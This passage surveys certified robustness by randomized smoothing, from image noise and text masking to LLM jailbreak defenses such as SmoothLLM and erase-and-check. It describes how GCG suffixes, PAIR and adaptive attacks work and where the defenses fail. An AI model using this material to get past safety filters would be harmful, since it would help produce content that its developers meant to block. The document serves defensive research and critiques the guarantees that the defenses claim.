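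*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general result. It allows the noise to vary arbitrarily from one input to the next, and its only accuracy requirement is that for any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier gets different vote shares on them. Even so, for p above 2 the certified radius is at most of order d^(1/p − 1/2). Gaussian noise reaches that rate, so no other noise can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The theorem covers two labels, but it also applies to current methods for many labels, because they bound each label's share separately. A method that treated many labels jointly might avoid this limit.

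### Using more than the vote share

All three results concern certificates that use only vote shares and hold for every base classifier, including one that just adds up pixels. Nobody would deploy such a classifier, and a certificate that could exclude classifiers like it might guarantee robustness to larger L-infinity changes.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a second vote under different noise. On ImageNet, this vote uses only noisy copies that lie relatively close to the image. The worst-case half-space cuts through this region too, so it gets some of the close copies wrong. If the real classifier gets all of them right, it cannot be that half-space, and the certificate can grow.

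Li, Zhang and colleagues prove an L2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d, assuming that every copy in the inner region gets the correct label. Dividing by √d gives an L-infinity radius of 0.02σ, which does not depend on the image size. At σ = 0.5, that is about 2.5 grey levels. The proof needs a special noise distribution because copies made with ordinary Gaussian noise all lie at nearly the same distance from the image.

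In practice, sampling removes most of the gain. Even if all 100,000 inner copies get the right label, the lower bound on the share labeled correctly stays slightly below 1. In simulations, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that this small gap quickly suppresses the √d growth. Their certificates were still consistently larger than the standard ones on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, and grew further with 200,000 to 800,000 copies. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) derives a bound that seems to grow faster than √d, then shows that it is the same bound in another form.

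*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) uses a different source of information, the gradient of the smoothed classifier, estimated from noisy copies of the input. Among all classifiers with a given vote share, a half-space has the steepest gradient. A flatter measured gradient therefore rules out the half-space and extends the L2 radius. If the gradient is near the maximum, the classifier is almost a half-space facing a known direction, so much larger changes are safe in most other directions.

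Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that the vote share and all its derivatives at one point determine the smoothed classifier everywhere. A certificate that used enough derivatives could come arbitrarily close to the true limit, so the barrier cannot apply to such methods, but the derivatives are hard to measure. With the gradient alone, the gains were large for L1 changes and for L2 changes to a single colour channel, but small for general L2 changes. Mohapatra and colleagues also report an improvement for L-infinity changes on CIFAR-10. Li, Zhang and colleagues call the practical benefit of gradients marginal given the number of samples required. According to Yang and colleagues, an earlier method that computes many statistics of the base classifier is about 100 times slower than using the vote share.

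Gradients may be more useful when the model predicts a number. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) certifies that a smoothed prediction moves by no more than a chosen tolerance. In estimating the rotation of handwritten digits, adding the gradient gave significantly larger radii than the previous best method.

### Shrinking the image

Cohen and colleagues argued that large images might not be a problem, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information and a larger picture should therefore tolerate more noise. Suppose we shrink a 224-by-224 image to 32 by 32 by averaging over blocks of 7 by 7 pixels. This reduces independent noise by a factor of 7, so a classifier that works at a given sigma on the small image can work at 7 times that sigma on the large one. Averaging doesn't enlarge an L-infinity change, so the conversion can divide by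 55 instead of 388, which removes the extra loss from the larger image.

The arithmetic is right, but the classifier now receives only a 32-by-32 picture. Kumar and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 at 8, 16 and 32 pixels a side and found that the gain in accuracy at higher resolution made up for the larger dimension. Between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, however, the L2 radius barely rose. People use high-resolution images mostly for tasks that need the detail, and for those tasks the L-infinity radius falls nearly as fast as the formula predicts.

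Blum and colleagues suggest cleverer compression, such as principal component analysis or an autoencoder, a network that learns a compact code for its input. But adding noise to a learned code gives a guarantee only about changes to the code. Khilji and colleagues note that a guarantee about the input also needs a proven limit on how much the code can change when the input changes. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, a review by Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), finds little work that tries to solve the dimension problem. The two attempts it singles out are projecting the data to fewer dimensions, which can also reduce computation, and double sampling, which increases it.

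*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) splits each image into two interleaved halves and averages the votes on them. (The 2025 method with a similar name, which chooses sigma for each image, is unrelated.) Because the attacker has to divide the change between the halves, the L2 radius grows by a factor of √2 if each half gets the same vote share as the whole image would. On 500 ImageNet images at radius 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 48.4% to 52.0% with ordinary noise training and from 46.2% to 53.4% with a diffusion denoiser. The 3.6-point gain with ordinary noise training could be due to chance.

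For Gaussian noise of fixed sigma, the L2 bound stays constant as the dimension d grows, although the paper presents the method as a remedy for an L2 radius that shrinks as 1/√d. The bound it cites multiplies 1/√d by the typical length of the noise, which grows as √d, so the two factors cancel. For L-infinity, a factor of √2 would raise the guarantee from a third of a grey level to just under half.

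### Noise that suits other attacks

Cohen and colleagues were right about several other kinds of change. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all pixel changes, and for it the cube-shaped noise that fails so badly against L-infinity does much better than Gaussian noise or the more sharply peaked Laplace noise. Let the noise on each pixel be uniform between −λ and λ. An attack with an L1 norm of s moves at most a fraction s/(2λ) of the cube outside its old position, so the winner's vote share can fall by no more than that. With two labels, the certified radius is therefore

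R = 2λ(p_A − ½)

An L-infinity attacker can change every pixel by ε, which makes s equal to dε, and this is where the 1/d above comes from. Yang and colleagues report these certified accuracies on ImageNet, in percent, at four L1 radii:

| Noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (earlier best) | 48 | 40 | 26 | 14 |
| Uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 25 |
| Uniform, with stability training | 60 | 55 | 48 | 39 |

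Stability training teaches the network to give similar outputs on clean and noisy copies of an input. Yang and colleagues also work out which shape of noise is best for each norm when the vote is close. The best shape is a cube for L1 and a ball for L2. For L-infinity it is a polytope with so many faces that it is hard to sample from, but a ball approximates it well, which is another reason to keep using Gaussian noise.

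Levine and Feizi use ablation against L0 attacks, which change a few pixels by any amount. Each copy keeps a small random selection of pixels and hides the rest, so most copies contain none of the altered ones. For a sticker or patch, each copy keeps one strip or block of the image, and a patch can touch only a limited number of these. For rotations, the noise is added to the angle, and the certificate covers a range of angles, with an allowance for errors from redrawing the rotated image on a pixel grid. Against poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, the defender trains many models on noisy or randomly subsampled versions of the data and takes a vote over their predictions.

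### Spoofed certificates

A certificate covers only the neighbourhood of the input that the classifier receives. In *Breaking Certified Defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploited this with the Shadow Attack. The attack does not limit the L2 or L-infinity size of the change. It searches for a smooth change with little shift in colour, which looks like a difference in lighting. The change is chosen to move the input deep inside the region of a wrong label, where almost all noisy copies get that label too. The smoothed classifier then returns the wrong label with a large certified radius.

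The certificate is still true, because no small change to the altered image would change its label, and the original image lies outside the certified ball. High dimension also helps the attacker here. Brightening an ImageNet picture by 8 grey levels is hard to notice, but the L2 length of that change is 19 times the radius of 0.641 that a 90% to 10% vote certifies at a sigma of 0.5. A large radius is therefore not evidence that an image is genuine or that its label is correct.

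## From word substitutions to language-model jailbreaks

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can, so smoothing for text replaces or hides words at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. Its certificates usually measure a change to the text by the number of words changed. The proofs are simpler than the one for images. If the noise often turns the original text and the altered text into the same noisy copy, the votes on the two can't differ by much.

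### Random synonyms and hidden words

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) consider an attacker who can replace any or all of the words in a text with synonyms from a known table. Their method, SAFER, randomly replaces each word with one from a set of related words, classifies many copies made this way and takes a vote.

Suppose the attacker changes "film" to "movie". If both words have the same set of random replacements, noisy copies of the original and altered texts follow the same distribution, so the attack has no effect. If the sets share 98% of their members, the attack can move a label's vote share by at most 2 percentage points. Overlaps multiply across changed words, so ten such changes can move it by at most 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3 points. The winner could lose that much and the runner-up could gain it, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 36.6 points.

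Ye and colleagues build the sets by following chains of synonyms, with at most 100 words in each. All the words in a connected group of fewer than 100 share a single set, so SAFER can certify a text even when every word may change. Larger sets would cover more groups but garble the text. With up to 1,000 words per set, a small network's accuracy on unaltered film reviews fell from 88% to 68%.

Ye and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB film reviews using BERT, a pretrained language model, as the base classifier. Without smoothing, BERT classified 91% of the reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under one synonym attack. The certificate does not cover misspellings or synonyms missing from the table.

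RanMASK, by Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, needs no table. It hides a random selection of words in each copy, much as ablation hides pixels, and certifies that no change to any d words alters the label. In a text of h words with s left visible, the chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, s)/C(h, s)

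where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Only these copies can change their votes. For a 40-word text with 4 words visible and 5 changed, Δ is 43%. If all those copies could turn against the winner, its share would have to be above 92.7% to stay above one half.

Zeng and colleagues lower this requirement by noting that a copy which already had the wrong label has no correct vote to lose. Their condition is

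p − βΔ > ½

where p is the winner's share among all copies and β is its share among copies that show at least one of the attacked positions. Hiding 90% of the words, they certified more than half of the texts in AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, against any five changed words. Accuracy on unaltered texts was 91.1%. Many words point to a news item's topic, but the sentiment of a film review can depend on one word. At the same masking rate, their sentiment classifier was right only about half the time.

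These certificates have a gap because β depends on which words the attacker picks. Zeng and colleagues estimate β from random positions and then use p in its place. In the 40-word example, a share of 88% is then enough for a certificate. But an attacker would choose the five most informative words. If copies showing any of them were right 97% of the time, changing them could reduce the winner's share to 47%. Setting β to 1 makes the proof valid for every choice of words, but certifies fewer changes. *RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to models that rank texts.

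### SmoothLLM and its assumption

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) points out that jailbreaks don't have to be small or hard to notice. The person typing the prompt is the attacker, and the added text can be longer than the harmful request, so a certificate that covers only a few changed words is of little use.

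SmoothLLM, by Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, starts from the observation that many jailbreaks are fragile. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated attack, searches for a suffix, a string of apparent gibberish that makes the model comply when it follows a harmful request. Changing a small part of the suffix usually breaks the attack. SmoothLLM exploits this in four steps:

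1. It makes N copies of the whole prompt and replaces q% of the characters in each with random ones.
2. It runs the language model on every copy.
3. A judge, which is a separate program or model, marks each response as jailbroken or not.
4. It takes a majority vote on these marks and returns one of the responses that agree with the majority.

Other versions insert random characters or replace a consecutive run of them.

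In the original experiments, GCG succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, two open models from 2023. With random replacement and more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%. Even two copies reduced the rate on Llama 2 to about 3%. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes persuasive prompts in ordinary language to jailbreak another. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it reduced it 29-fold on GPT-3.5. All of these models are now several generations old.

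The noise also damages harmless prompts. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Under heavier noise, the model sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges counted these replies as jailbreaks.

Robey and colleagues also give a formula for the probability that the defense works. It assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable": the jailbreak fails whenever k or more of the suffix's characters change, and succeeds otherwise. Let the prompt have m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and let M be the number that SmoothLLM changes in each copy. The probability that one copy fails to jailbreak the model is then

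α = Σ C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i)/C(m, M), summed over i from k to the smaller of M and m_S

The vote succeeds if at least half of the copies fail to jailbreak the model:

defense probability = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

(The original paper misprints the first factor of α as C(M, i). The version here also leaves out a small correction for random characters that happen to match the ones they replace.)

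Take a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix, and change 24 characters in each of ten copies. On average, 10 of the 24 changes fall in the suffix. The result depends heavily on k:

| k | One copy stops the attack | The vote stops the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 58% | 80% |
| 12 | 25% | 8% |

At k = 12, more copies would make the defense worse, because most copies jailbreak the model and a larger vote is more likely to match that majority.

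The defender can't know which row applies. To use Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the defender needs only the vote share, which can be estimated. But k depends on the suffix, which the attacker chooses, perhaps after the defender has fixed q and N. The formula is correct if the assumption holds, but it can't rule out an attack that violates that assumption.

The assumption also fails for known attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed increasing numbers of characters in jailbreak prompts and measured how often the attacks still worked. Success declined gradually, with no sudden drop to zero at any k. For GCG on Llama 2, their fitted curve is

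success rate = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

so about 1.3% of attacks would survive however many characters change. When the changed characters are consecutive, the corresponding floor is 4.3%.

They allow for these exceptions by calling a suffix "(k, ε)-unstable" if a copy with at least k changed suffix characters still jailbreaks the model with probability at most ε. The earlier sum for α, multiplied by (1 − ε), is then a lower bound on α. In the example with k = 8, an ε of 0.05 reduces the bound on α from 86% to 82%, and the defense probability from 99.9% to 99.6%.

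That small reduction is misleading if ε is an average over many suffixes, as it is in their worked example. Suppose 5% of suffixes still work after almost any change and the rest always fail. The average matches an ε of 0.05, but the vote stops only 95% of attacks, because when a suffix does still work, it works in all ten copies. The definition applies to each suffix separately, so an average can't show that it holds. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only two 7-billion-parameter models and assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense. They acknowledge that the fitted curves may not apply to other models and attacks.

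Semantic smoothing replaces random typos with meaningful rewriting, but it has no certificate. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) have a language model paraphrase, summarize, translate or otherwise rewrite each copy of the prompt before the vote. A summary can drop the fictional story that disguises a harmful request, whereas random typos leave the story readable. A small trained network chooses the kind of rewriting for each prompt. Vicuna's accuracy in following instructions fell from 46.8% to 44.2% with semantic smoothing, and to 29.2% or less with SmoothLLM. Ready-made PAIR prompts succeeded 20% of the time against semantic smoothing and at least 46% of the time against SmoothLLM.

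### Erasing tokens until the request reappears

Erase-and-check, by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, gives a guarantee without assuming anything about how fragile the attack is. It uses a safety filter, a classifier that labels text as harmful or safe. To defend against added suffixes, it runs the filter on the full prompt, then removes tokens (words or pieces of words) from the end one at a time, up to d tokens, and runs the filter again after each removal. If the filter flags any of these versions, the prompt counts as harmful.

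Suppose the filter recognizes a harmful request P, and an attacker appends six tokens that would fool it. When erase-and-check removes the last six tokens, only P remains, and the filter flags it regardless of what those tokens were. The same argument covers every suffix of up to d tokens, including those found by future attacks.

The core guarantee does not require randomness. If the filter always gives the same answer, the method is certain to catch P plus a suffix whenever the filter catches P alone. If the filter's answers vary, the chance of catching P plus a suffix is at least the chance of catching P alone. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on harmful prompts without an attack. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues measured a rate of 92% with Llama 2 as the filter. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, caught all 120 test prompts.

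A majority vote over the same versions would do worse. Once the attacker adds more than d/2 tokens, most versions still contain part of the suffix, and the filter might label all of those safe. With d = 20, voting can guarantee detection only for suffixes of up to 10 tokens, compared with 20 for erase-and-check. Erase-and-check needs only one flagged version because it only has to stop harmful prompts from passing as safe. It doesn't certify that safe prompts keep their label.

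If the added tokens can be anywhere, the number of versions to check grows quickly. For a 40-token prompt and up to 20 added tokens:

| Where the added tokens are | Growth for n tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | n · d | 611 |
| Scattered | n^d | about 619 billion |

Checking for scattered tokens is practical only for very small d. On short safe prompts, the DistilBERT version took 28 seconds per prompt when erasing up to six tokens.

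Each extra version is another chance for a false alarm. Removing the end of "How do I steal the show at a wedding?" leaves "How do I steal". If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of versions independently, it would reject 19% of safe prompts after 21 checks and almost all of them after 611. Neighbouring versions are nearly the same text, so their errors overlap and the actual rates were much lower. Llama 2 passed 97% of safe prompts when checking for suffixes of up to 20 tokens. Its accuracy fell faster when checking for blocks in the middle, and beyond 12 erased tokens both accuracy and running time became significantly worse. DistilBERT passed about 98% for both suffixes and middle blocks, helped by training on shortened versions of safe prompts.

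Those safe prompts were short general-knowledge questions written by ChatGPT, averaging about 15 tokens. On more demanding instructions, Ji and colleagues found that erase-and-check did much more harm, reducing Vicuna's accuracy from 46.8% to 22.9%.

The guarantee covers only added tokens. If an attacker rewrites the request, as PAIR does, erasing tokens cannot recover an original prompt. The guarantee also depends on the filter recognizing the plain request as harmful. A faster randomized version checks only a sample of the shortened prompts. When it checked 30% of them, it caught over 90% of GCG attacks on the DistilBERT filter, but it has no certificate because the sample may miss the one that equals P.

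### Two certificates from 2026

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies random masking to a full language model. In each copy of the prompt, a random part of the user's text is hidden, but the application's instructions and formatting are kept. The model's responses to these copies count as votes on whether to refuse. Ordinary language models perform poorly when tokens are missing, so Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on prompts with hidden tokens.

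The certificate is meant to cover any replacement of up to r tokens in the user's text, provided the attacker can't alter the fixed part. The attacker described in the paper can also insert and delete tokens, but the proof compares two texts of equal length, position by position, so it doesn't cover an added suffix.

The proof resembles RanMASK's with β set to 1. If ρ is the chance that a copy hides all r changed tokens, the winner can lose at most 1 − ρ of the votes and its rival can gain at most the same share. The lead must therefore exceed 2(1 − ρ). The paper derives this condition but states the theorem with 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by 1.

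This error invalidates the paper's main result. The recommended setting keeps 70% of the tokens, so each copy has only a 30% chance of hiding a given changed token. The proof then requires a lead of more than 140 percentage points, which is impossible, so this setting cannot certify robustness to even one changed token. The paper reports a median certified radius of eight tokens at this setting. Even the misprinted condition would allow a radius of at most seven, given 100,000 unanimous votes and an error rate of 0.1%.

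A valid certificate for even one token requires hiding more than half of the text. Keeping only 10% could certify about six replaced tokens if the votes were nearly unanimous. But at that setting the model scores 34.2% on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%. It scores 68.3% when it sees 90% of the tokens. Cheng and colleagues found that the GCG attack's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2% at the recommended setting, but this was measured against one attack.

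Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, adapt denoised smoothing to prompts. Their method first corrupts characters or words in each copy, as SmoothLLM does, and then has a language model rewrite the result as normal text before the vote. If each of N copies leads to a refusal with probability α, they prove that the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

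α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N))

For ten copies and a 95% guarantee, this requires an α of about 89%. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but an exact calculation shows that 70% is enough.

The larger problem is that the theorem doesn't define a set of changes it covers. It shows how a vote amplifies a refusal rate that is already high, but the rate for a new jailbreak may be low. To link α to the amount of noise, Lin and colleagues assume that the refusal rate rises by at least a fixed amount with each increase in corruption. They call this amount a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast a function can change, so it doesn't guarantee any rise.

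The rewriting preserves more usefulness than SmoothLLM does. On a test of following instructions, GPT-3.5 scored 63.2% without a defense, 61.2% with disrupt-and-rectify smoothing and 44.0% with SmoothLLM. On Llama 2, ten copies took 7.7 seconds, versus 0.7 seconds for one. PAIR still succeeded on 20% of requests against Vicuna, and AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines several jailbreak strategies, succeeded on 38%. In tests by Ji and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, attacks adapted to the defense at least sometimes got through SmoothLLM, semantic smoothing, erase-and-check and disrupt-and-rectify smoothing.
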